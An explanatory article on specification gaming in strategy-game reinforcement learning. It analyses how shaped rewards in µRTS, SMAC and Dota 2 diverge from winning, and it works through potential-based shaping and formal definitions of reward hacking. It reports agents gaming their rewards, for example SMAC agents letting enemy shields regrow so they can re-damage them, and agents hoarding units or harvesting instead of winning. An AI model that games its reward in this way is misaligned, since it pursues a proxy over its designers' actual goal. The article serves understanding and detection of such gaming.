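# Specification gaming in real-time strategy games: how proxy rewards diverge from the goal, and how to detect it

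## Why strategy-game agents are trained on substitutes for winning

Real-time strategy games are computer games in which opposing players build economies and armies on a shared map and use the armies to destroy each other. All players give orders at the same time instead of taking turns. Researchers use these games to study reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An untrained agent that acts at random almost never wins, so it would rarely receive any reward if only victory counted. Designers therefore commonly reward smaller events along the way, such as mining, building or hitting an enemy. An agent can then collect a lot of reward without winning. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the reward as the designer wrote it without achieving what the designer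 wanted.

### The games

In Blizzard's StarCraft II, a typical real-time strategy game, each player begins with a base and a few workers, who mine minerals and gas. The player spends these on buildings, which produce soldiers and machines, and a side that loses all its buildings loses the match. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). Early choices can take most of that time to show their effect. For example, a player who spends the first minerals on extra workers will be weaker after two minutes but richer after ten. Players also see only the ground near their own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so they have to send scouts to find out what the enemy is building.

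Players call running the economy macromanagement and handling individual units in a fight micromanagement. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that covers only micromanagement. It consists of 14 small battles in which a separate agent controls each friendly unit and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Some battles require a particular tactic. *SMACv2* (2022), a paper on the benchmark's successor, highlights one in which three Stalkers have to shoot at five Zealots while staying out of their reach.

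µRTS (say "micro-RTS") is a bare-bones academic game on a small grid, with workers, bases, barracks and three types of fighter, and usually with no fog of war. Its attraction is cost. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, which beat professional players, occupied 3,072 specialised processor cores and 50,400 ordinary ones for 44 days, according to Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*; their own µRTS agent took about 60 hours on one machine. Hand-written programs won most of the game's competitions until Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, reported the first win by an agent trained with deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks.

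*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Winter, 2021) describes training agents to play CodeCraft, a small game Winter had written earlier. Each side starts with a single drone, harvests crystals to build more, and wins by eliminating every enemy drone. Games typically end within five minutes.

Dota 2 is closely related to real-time strategy games. Two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one hero and spends gold to improve it. A team wins by destroying a structure called the Ancient in the enemy base. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019.

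### How an agent learns

At every step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state (under fog of war, only the visible part of it), and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing is the policy. In the agents discussed here a neural network computes a probability for each action and the agent draws one accordingly. The reward function then returns a number, very often zero. A whole match leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the sum of those rewards is the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

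$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Small differences in the discount factor γ have a large effect over a long match. Huang and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives OpenAI Five's γ as 1 − 1/6300, or roughly 0.99984, so a reward 6,300 steps away keeps 37% of its value.

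After each batch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a higher return than predicted become more likely, and actions followed by a lower return become less likely. The network also learns to make these predictions. The reward is the only part of this process that carries information about the game's goal.

### Why a reward for winning is hard to learn from

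The win/loss reward is a faithful measure of success, and Vinyals and colleagues call it "the real reward that we care about". The agent receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the match. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) name two obstacles to learning from such rare rewards. The agent may never come across one, and if it does, it has to work out which of its many actions led to it.

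The size of the µRTS action space gives an idea of the first obstacle. An order in that game has eight parts: the map cell holding the unit to command, one of six action types (do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce, attack), a direction for each of moving, harvesting, returning and producing, one of six things to produce, and a cell to attack. On a map of height h and width w the number of combinations is

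$$hw \times 6 \times 4^4 \times 6 \times hw = 9216\,(hw)^2.$$

On a 10×10 map, that comes to 92,160,000 possible orders at each step. This overstates the number of distinct orders, because an order to move doesn't use the parts about producing or attacking. Counting only the parts that matter for each action type leaves 137 orders per cell, or 13,700 in all. Most of those are invalid because they are for cells where the agent has no unit.

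This hampers learning even on a task much easier than winning. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), the agent only had to harvest resources. It earned +1 whenever a worker picked up a resource and +1 whenever the worker brought it home, and the worker started near the resources. On a 24×24 map, usually only two of the 576 cells held something the agent could command, so a random choice of unit was right about once in 288 attempts. On maps of 10×10 and larger, agents that had to learn which orders were valid ended up with an average return between 0 and 1. Agents with a filter that let them select and target only valid units reached 40 on every map.

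Filters of this kind are now routine. They remove invalid orders but don't show the agent which valid ones are useful. In one of the *Action Guidance* experiments, Huang and Ontañón used such a filter and gave the agent +1 for each combat unit it produced. To earn the first reward, the agent had to harvest enough resources, build a barracks and produce a combat unit from it. Over ten training runs, it produced an average of 0.00 units. With extra rewards for harvesting, returning resources and building, the average was 9.57. Producing a combat unit is still much easier than defeating an opponent that fights back.

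Full StarCraft II is harder still. On the original interface, an agent chose among roughly 100 million possible actions at a time. Even in a practice task with a short list of actions, where the aim was to build as many marines as possible, random play averaged fewer than one marine, while a human tester averaged 138. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on the full game for 600 million steps against the easiest built-in opponent, and none learned to win a single match. This was true whether the reward was the win/loss result or the game's own running score, so more frequent rewards were not enough by themselves. AlphaStar learned to win full matches two years later, but its training used records of human play.

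The second obstacle is that a chance win doesn't show which actions helped produce it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) puts a Dota 2 match at about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. A single +1 at the end makes all 20,000 actions look better than predicted, including the mistakes. Only averaging over many wins and losses separates useful actions from incidental ones. If the agent loses every match, the predicted return settles at a loss, every result matches the prediction, and the adjustments stop carrying information about which actions were better.

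*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone in SMAC as "prohibitively hard in most tasks", even though the battles are short and involve no economy.

### The goal, the reward and the behaviour

So designers write a proxy reward, which stands in for winning and is easier to learn from. In these games it is usually a shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate events to the win/loss reward or replaces it. Huang and colleagues used a shaped reward for µRTS that gives 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each worker, 0.2 for each building, 1 for each valid attack order and 4 for each combat unit. They picked the amounts by hand with very little tuning. OpenAI also used a shaped reward for Dota 2. Berner and colleagues wanted the highest probability of beating professional players, but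 in practice they maximised a reward that also counted things like deaths and resources. They report that these additional signals were important for training to succeed.

When an agent is trained on a substitute for winning, the intended goal, the written reward and the learned behaviour can differ. In SMAC the intended goal is to win the battle, and Samvelyan and colleagues judge agents by the share of battles they win. The default reward, however, is given for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning. The agent learns whatever behaviour earned the most reward during training. The three agree only as long as damage and kills lead to victory in every situation the agent can bring about, including ones no designer pictured. Huang and Ontañón imagine a chess agent that receives a reward of +1 for every captured piece and could learn to take as many pieces as possible and lose the game. Such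 intermediate rewards can change which play is best unless they take a restricted form known as potential-based shaping.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute it to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The standard example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly,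 timing each pass to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

Later retellings, including that of Krakovna and colleagues, treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that someone gave the agent. According to OpenAI, they were the game's own score, so a proxy can go wrong even when nobody has added anything to it. Reading the scoring rule alone would not have exposed the problem. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the loop worked only because the targets come back in a spot where a boat can circle. They sort such cases by whether the agent exploits the reward itself or a gap or bug in the game around it. The boundary is fuzzy, and both kinds have occurred in SMAC.

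The boat's 20% higher score suggests that the fault lay in its reward, because an agent that has merely failed to learn gets both a poor return and a poor result. The StarCraft II agents of 2017 that never won under the win/loss reward had a faithful reward but earned little of it, so rewriting the goal would have been the wrong repair. Poor learning can also hide a bad reward, since a weak algorithm may never discover the loophole that a stronger one finds. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that getting the specification right can matter more as algorithms improve.

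Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure that can happen even when the reward is correct. The agent does what the designer wants throughout training, but in new situations it competently pursues something else that had always coincided with the goal. In µRTS, Huang and colleagues always started their agent in the top left corner of one map, with the enemy at the bottom right. A hypothetical agent trained from that position, and rewarded only for winning, might learn to march its army to the bottom right corner. It would win in training, but if it started in the bottom right corner instead, it would send its army to its own base. No training match would have distinguished "destroy the enemy" from "go to that corner". The CoastRunners failure, by contrast, was visible during training to anyone who watched the boat as well as the score.

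Specification gaming can also be hard to distinguish from play that is merely surprising. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the loophole cases at opposite ends of one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. In a strategy game, the judgement depends largely on what the designer counts as winning by ordinary play. An attack with workers in the opening minutes looks crude, but few designers would call it a loophole, because it destroys the enemy base.

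## When a substitute reward changes what the best play is

A designer who adds rewards for intermediate events wants the agent to learn faster and still end up playing to win. The best policy under a reward function is the one with the highest expected return, and algebra can sometimes show whether the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under the win/loss reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward for which it always is. They worked with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state.

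### Extra reward that cancels out

The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of the game. It could be an estimate of how well the match is going, or simply the number of combat units the agent owns. Whenever the game moves from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Roughly, the agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over a match of T steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

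$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If G is the original return, the shaped return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is zero in every state where a match can end, then G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over the starting state s₀, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same in a game that never ends, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

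If Φ is the number of combat units the agent owns and γ = 0.99, producing the first unit gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Each later step that the unit survives gives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. When the unit dies or the match ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent receives −1. Discounted to the moment of production, these rewards sum to exactly zero, however long the unit lasts. The agent gets an early hint that producing units is worthwhile, but units increase its total return only by helping it win.

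The shaping reward lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions stays the same.

The cancellation is arithmetic within a single trajectory, so it holds whatever the opponent does and however much of the map the fog hides from the agent, provided the training program can compute Φ. But it only preserves the ranking of policies. An agent that learns badly may still end up with a poor policy, and a misleading potential can slow learning by making bad positions look promising.

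Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based changes and rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, any change to the reward may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer can assume more about the game. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to show that it is.

### The end of the match

Training often breaks the requirement that Φ be zero at the end, because researchers commonly cut matches off at a time limit. Huang and colleagues, for example, stopped their µRTS training matches after 2,000 ticks of the game clock. The agent may then have a large army, and a large potential, when play stops. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the final state, which depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return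 is no longer the same as maximising the original return.

Discounting doesn't make the leftover negligible in a long match, because the reward for winning also arrives at the end and shrinks by almost the same factor. Suppose again that Φ counts combat units and a win is worth +1. Before the discounting common to both, an agent that runs out the clock with ten units gets 9.9, while one that wins at the same moment with eight gets 8.92, so the best policy is now one that hoards an army.

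The standard repair, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in the state where the match ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does the same for more complicated shaping rewards, zeroing the potential at the last step. The drawback is that if the only true reward is for reaching a goal, every trajectory that misses the goal has the same return. In a strategy game that rewards only a win, an agent that came within one building of victory would get no more in total than one that never left its base. The shaping would still help the agent learn, because the agent that came close would receive more of its reward early on.

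### Fixed payments for events

Most shaped rewards in these games give the agent a fixed amount each time some event happens and never subtract it later, rather than using potentials. Loops, meaning sequences of play that return the game to an earlier state, show why such rewards fail the test. Under a potential-based reward, every loop of n steps from state s earns the same total, γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s). A fixed reward of +1 for some event gives a positive total to a loop that contains the event and zero to an equally long loop from the same state in which the agent waits, and no choice of Φ can produce both totals.

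If an agent can repeat a rewarded sequence of actions often enough, the accumulated reward can exceed the reward for winning. For example, an agent rewarded for damage can keep attacking an enemy whose shield regenerates between hits. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes to rewards that were not potential-based.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, every step of a loop can earn something under potential-based shaping, although researchers sometimes write that a loop earns nothing. For example, let Φ be minus the distance to the enemy base. A unit standing still ten cells away earns (0.99 − 1) × (−10) = 0.1 on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 if it stands there forever. By the formula above, every other policy starting from the same position also collects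 a total of 10 from the shaping, so standing still gains no advantage.

### What the µRTS weights make worthwhile

Two published µRTS reward functions show how large the effect of fixed rewards can be. Huang and Ontañón used one in their experiments against a random opponent, and Huang and colleagues used the other to train their competition-level agent.

| Event | Huang and Ontañón | Huang and colleagues |
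|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | +10 |
| Losing | no payment | −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 | +1 |
| Returning resources to base | +1 | no payment |
| Producing a worker | +1 | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Issuing a valid attack order | +1 | +1 |
| Producing a combat unit | +7 | +4 |
| Moving closer to the enemy base | +0.2 per unit of distance | no payment |

With the weights in the middle column, producing one combat unit earns more reward than winning the match. Discounting widens the gap because units come earlier than victory. At γ = 0.99, a combat unit produced 100 steps from now is worth 7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ now, or about 2.56, while a win 400 steps from now is worth 5 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.09.

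Harvesting can also compete with victory. Suppose an agent could collect +1 every ten steps without end, with the first payment ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 the payments are worth

$$\gamma^{10}+\gamma^{20}+\gamma^{30}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 9.5.$$

An immediate win is worth 5. Eight payments, spread over 80 steps, are already enough to beat it.

Resources on a µRTS map run out, so the sum is an upper limit. The agent can harvest first and win later, and the reward favours this delay. Postponing a win by ten steps reduces its discounted reward by 5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), about 0.48, while harvesting one more resource in that time adds about 0.90. As long as the agent can win at any time, its best plan is to keep the enemy alive until the map has no resources left. It still wins if enough time remains and the enemy doesn't recover. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, some agents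 trained on these weights rushed the enemy with workers, while others concentrated on harvesting and production.

By the same sum, if the agent can collect +1 every ten steps, finishing the match is better than continuing only if a win is worth more than about 9.5. The +10 in the right-hand column is just above this threshold. With two workers who each bring in +1 every ten steps, the threshold doubles to about 18.9, and +10 is too little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can gain more shaped reward through "other good behaviors than winning the game outright", as they could with OpenAI Five's reward. They avoided very large rewards for winning and losing because, anecdotally, large values make reinforcement learning algorithms perform worse, so raising the reward for winning is a less simple remedy than the arithmetic suggests.

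Unlike the other rewards, the one for approaching the enemy base is based on the change in distance from one step to the next, so the agent loses it again when it retreats. It is a potential-based reward with Φ equal to −0.2 times the distance, except that it lacks the factor γ. A unit that stepped one cell forward and one cell back forever would receive about 0.1 in total, compared with the reward of 7 for a combat unit.

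A designer could convert several of the other rewards in the same way. For example, with a potential of 7 for each combat unit, the agent would lose reward when it lost a unit and lose the rest at the end of the match. Rewards for attack orders are harder to convert because a potential depends on the state, and an order that misses may not change the state. The program would have to add a running count of orders to the state and cancel the reward for that count at the end.

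### Hackable rewards

Because so many hand-written rewards fall outside the potential-based form, it is useful to have a definition of what can go wrong with them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

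J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The win/loss reward and the shaped reward that uses Huang and Ontañón's weights form a hackable pair. Without discounting or the rewards for approaching the enemy, a policy that wins with a worker rush after four attack orders earns 1 under the win/loss reward and 9 under the shaped one. A policy that produces two combat units and then lets time run out earns 0 under the win/loss reward and at least 14 under the shaped one.

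Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, a proxy cannot be vaguer than the true reward without sometimes contradicting it. Unless one of the rewards is constant, so that every policy earns the same, the two rewards either rank all policies identically or are hackable, meaning that they rank some two policies in opposite orders.

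The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a match. A mixture plays the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. (The two rewards must agree on which policies are best and worst, or the pair is already hackable.) A higher probability of playing the best policy means a higher expected return under both rewards. A third policy might do as well under the win/loss reward as a mixture that plays the best policy 30% of the time, and as well under the proxy as one that plays it 60% of the time. A 45% mixture then does better than the third policy at winning but worse by the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The pair avoids this only if both rewards match every policy to the same mixture, in which case they rank all policies the same way.

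Agents in µRTS or StarCraft II sample each action separately instead of making one random choice at the start, so Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for them. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. It reaches the same conclusion, which also holds if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming that training will eliminate the odd cases.

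Finite sets of policies are an exception. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and never reverses its ranking of any two policies. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until it first ties two policies it originally ranked differently, just before it would reverse their order. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it turns some strict preferences into ties, keeps all existing ties and reverses no preferences.

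However, not every pair of policies can be made to tie. Their example is a game with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. These can be ranked in 24 orders, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be made to tie without making the whole reward constant.

A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the exception covers them. But the result guarantees only that some harmless proxy exists, and gives no reason to think a hand-written reward is one. The exception also explains how a bad reward can look good in a small comparison. If a designer tests a reward on five scripted bots, which are a finite set, the reward may rank all five correctly and still misrank a policy the agent discovers in training.

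A reward that leaves out part of the goal can also rank outcomes in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two outcomes. But rewarding it for only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although two clean rooms are better than one. As a rule of thumb for this example, leaving rooms out is harmless if their combined value is no greater than that of any single rewarded room. Giving equal rewards for rooms of unequal value can also cause a reversal. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a robot that gets 1 for each room will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) to cleaning only the kitchen (3). If the kitchen is worth 2 instead, there is no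 such conflict.

A combat reward that counts damage dealt but not damage taken may easily fail that rule. The uncounted losses can decide the battle. A policy that trades its whole army for a little extra damage would score higher than one that wins carefully.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because a single pair of misranked policies makes a reward hackable even if no training run would encounter either one. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current situation. They say that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. For evidence on how often it does, they cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in which deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

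### How bad is the misranking?

Hackability also doesn't measure harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a hackable proxy may still produce a policy that is better than having no agent. They discuss an alternative definition by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), under which a trained policy hacks the proxy if it does better than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

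This definition is more practical for a strategy game, because a designer can use a scripted bot as the reference policy and play the matches. Marklund and colleagues caution that the designer can choose any reference policy, and falling short of a very good one isn't necessarily a disaster. With only one point of comparison, the definition also treats a narrow shortfall the same as a severe one.

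They propose measuring against the "baseline value" instead, which is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. This works for a household robot, because doing nothing leaves the house as it was. It works less well for a strategy game, where a side that receives no orders loses to almost any opponent that attacks. Hardly any trained agent would fall below that baseline, even one that spent the whole match farming rewards. A competent reference policy is therefore a more informative comparison for strategy games, and the difference in win rate provides the missing scale.

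The outcome also depends on how strongly the agent optimises the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that maximises a fixed proxy while a penalty keeps it close to a harmless starting policy. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true goal can lead to better results than the starting policy if the penalty is strong enough. Without the penalty, and under further conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a proxy does much worse than the starting policy.

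The pessimistic half of this work assumes that the true goal is too complex to write down. But in these games, "win the match" takes one line of code, and the difficulty is learning from it. The optimistic half is more relevant because it gives a reason why a crude shaped reward can be useful early in training and harmful if the agent keeps maximising it.

### Treating means as ends

Mining, building and fighting are worth rewarding only because they lead to victory. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward treats such means as if they were valuable in themselves. They distinguish the reward of a state, which the agent receives there and then, from its value, which also includes the rewards it can expect later. A full treasury in a strategy game has high value and no reward. A proxy conflates the two if, up to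 rescaling and adding a constant, it is a blend of reward and value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value under the best policy, and β, somewhere above 0 and up to 1, is the degree of conflation.

The main example has three states. The agent usually sits in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

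Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer sets the reward for the instrumental state to M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent that stays in that state forever averages 5 per step, while one that keeps moving on averages only about 1.03, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay in the instrumental state, which earns a true average of −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

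The theorem covers only this three-state example. From it they draw two conditions that they expect to make other environments vulnerable:

- There are states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often.
- There are states with high value that the agent can visit often, but whose reward is well below average.

A strategy game meets the condition about rare rewards almost perfectly. A player can win at most once per match, and winning ends the match and all further rewards. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar situation in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward function, learned from human judgements, also gave credit for getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

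Resource gathering only partly meets the condition about frequent, valuable states. It raises the chance of winning, the agent can do it on most steps, and it earns nothing under the win/loss reward. But the minerals run out, so the agent can't stay in its instrumental state forever as it can in the three-state example. Its reward is also hardly "well below average", since a player who wins once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001 per step and a player who only gathers averages 0. An agent that only gathers will draw against a passive enemy, which is a disappointing result but not the worst one, and may well lose to an enemy that attacks. Activities that the agent can repeat indefinitely are closer to the three-state example than mining is.

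A reward can include knowledge of value without changing the best policy. The value function V\* is harmful when the agent receives it as a reward for being in a state, but safe when used as a potential Φ that is set to zero at the end of the match. For example, an agent rewarded at every step for having a large army has a reason to prolong the match. That reason disappears if the agent is rewarded only for changes in the army's size and the final size is subtracted when the match ends.

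A related option is to reward each action by its advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action available in that state. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) showing that this also preserves the best policy when the advantages are exact. When Knox and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards that only approximated the advantages, the agents performed poorly in some tasks with a definite end.

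## How agents exploit payments for intermediate events

Rewards for intermediate events have gone wrong in several ways in strategy games. Some agents earned the same reward repeatedly by attacking enemies that recovered between attacks, and others kept what they owned and never attacked. Other cases look like exploitation but result at least as much from poor learning.

### Hitting the same shield twice

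The clearest example comes from SMAC, the benchmark of small StarCraft II battles. Its designers wanted agents that win. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a free-standing replica of the benchmark, lists the default rewards as 1 point for each point of health or shield the enemy team loses, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. A shield is an outer layer that attackers must remove before they can damage a unit's health. All units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields, which grow back if the unit takes no damage for a while.

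Mikayel Samvelyan, the SMAC paper's first author, said in an account published by Dharna and colleagues in 2026 that when the agents had a chance to finish off Protoss units, they let them recover their shields, damaged them again, and repeated the cycle. He doesn't say how the team noticed. The return would have looked excellent, but a replay could have shown the agents sparing enemies they could have killed.

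Agents could earn as much by repeatedly removing enemy shields as by winning. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a Zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and a Stalker has 80 of each. Removing a Zealot's shield earns 50, so doing it four times earns as much as the 200 for victory. A Stalker's shield would have to be removed two and a half times. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, removing all five Zealots' shields once earns 250, more than the reward for winning. If each point of damage could count only once, maximising SMAC's reward would force a team to neutralise every enemy unit, as the same paper states it does.

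As with harvesting in µRTS, the agents can farm first and win afterwards, so the main drawback is the delay. Suppose one Zealot is left, with no shield and 10 health points. Killing it now earns 10 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, or 220. If the agents wait n steps for the shield to regrow before they strip it and kill the Zealot, they earn about 270 × 0.99ⁿ, with the discount factor of 0.99 from Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments. This is more than 220 only if n is at most 20. A step in the replica lasts half a second of game time, so the shield would have to recover fully within ten seconds, including the time before regrowth starts, and farming a lone survivor may well earn less than killing it immediately.

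The agents have the strongest incentive to hold back when many enemies are alive. If all five Zealots are down to 10 health points, killing them immediately earns a reward of 300, while waiting n steps for all their shields to regenerate earns about 550 × 0.99ⁿ. Waiting is better if it takes no more than 60 steps, or half a minute.

The expected reward for victory also depends on the agents' chance of winning. For a team that wins one battle in four, the expected bonus is 50, the same as the reward for depleting a single Zealot's shield. A battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat, but the agents keep all the reward they earned from damage. The incentive to farm damage is therefore strongest for agents that haven't yet learned to win.

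In 11 of SMAC's 14 battles, agents could in principle earn reward repeatedly by damaging enemies that then recover. Six of these battles have Protoss enemies, whose shields regenerate. Four have Zerg enemies, which regain health, and one has an enemy Medivac, an aircraft that heals soldiers.

### When recovery itself earns a reward

SMAC's default reward function has a further oddity, which *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on a method for training teams of agents, describes. At each step the program calculates D, the enemy team's net loss of health and shield points, with regained points counting as negative. It adds 10 for each of the k enemies killed in that step and takes the absolute value, so that the reward is never negative:

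$$r = |D + 10k|.$$

If nobody attacks and five Zealots each regain one shield point, D is −5 and the agents receive +5. If the agents also do 5 points of damage in that step, the damage and the regained shield cancel and the agents receive nothing, so attacking can reduce their reward. Agents that strip a Zealot's shield and then withdraw until the shield has regenerated earn 50 for the damage and up to another 50 for the recovery.

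SMAC also has a setting that drops the absolute value, so regrowth reduces the reward. The table shows how many complete cycles earn as much as the reward of 200 for a victory, ignoring discounting.

| Treatment of regrowth | Zealot (50 shield points) | Stalker (80 shield points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rewarded, through the absolute value | 2 | 1.25 |
| Subtracted | never | never |

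Subtracting reward as the Zealot's shield regrows removes the profit, because the agents lose 50 during the regrowth and can only earn that 50 back by removing the shield again. With discounting, they lose slightly more than they regain, since the deductions come first. Apart from the missing factor γ, the reward for damage is now potential-based, with Φ equal to minus the enemy team's total health and shields. Agents that lose a battle still keep the reward for any damage that remains at the end, so the reward can still misrank policies.

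*UneVEn* also compares the reward functions in training. The setting that drops the absolute value normally penalises agents for their own losses, at half the rate it rewards enemy losses. Setting that penalty to zero isolates the effect of the absolute value. On most maps, two standard training methods, VDN and QMIX, performed about equally well under the default reward and the versions without the absolute value, with or without the penalty. On some maps, these versions, which subtract regrowth, did better than the default. The paper's hypothesis for this difference is that the absolute value can reward agents for letting enemies regain health.

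The flaw doesn't ruin training in general. Under the default reward, QMIX won more than 95% of its test battles in all five scenarios that Samvelyan and colleagues class as easy, including one against three Stalkers and five Zealots. It is unclear from these win rates whether the agents farmed shields before winning, because a win counts the same either way.

The size of the return can sometimes reveal that agents are earning extra reward from regenerating health and shields. SMAC divides the reward by the total available from damage, kills and victory, then multiplies it by 20, so a win should bring a return of 20. Michalski and colleagues warn that the actual total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. In the battle against five Zealots, the enemies' health and shields are worth 750 points, the kills 50 and the win 200, for a total of 1,000. Each point therefore adds 0.02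 to the return, a Zealot's shield adds 1 and victory adds 4. Without regeneration, a team that fails to win can't reach 16. A return of 16 or more in a lost battle therefore means that some points counted more than once or that the agents were rewarded for the regeneration itself.

### Later versions of SMAC

Dharna and colleagues mention that the designers patched the shield exploit but don't describe the patch. The patch evidently didn't remove the problem from the default reward, since *UneVEn* still described the absolute value in 2020. SMAClite copied SMAC's default configuration in 2023, so its returns can also exceed 20. A harder set of battles in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still rewards damage, with 10 for each kill and 200 for a win.

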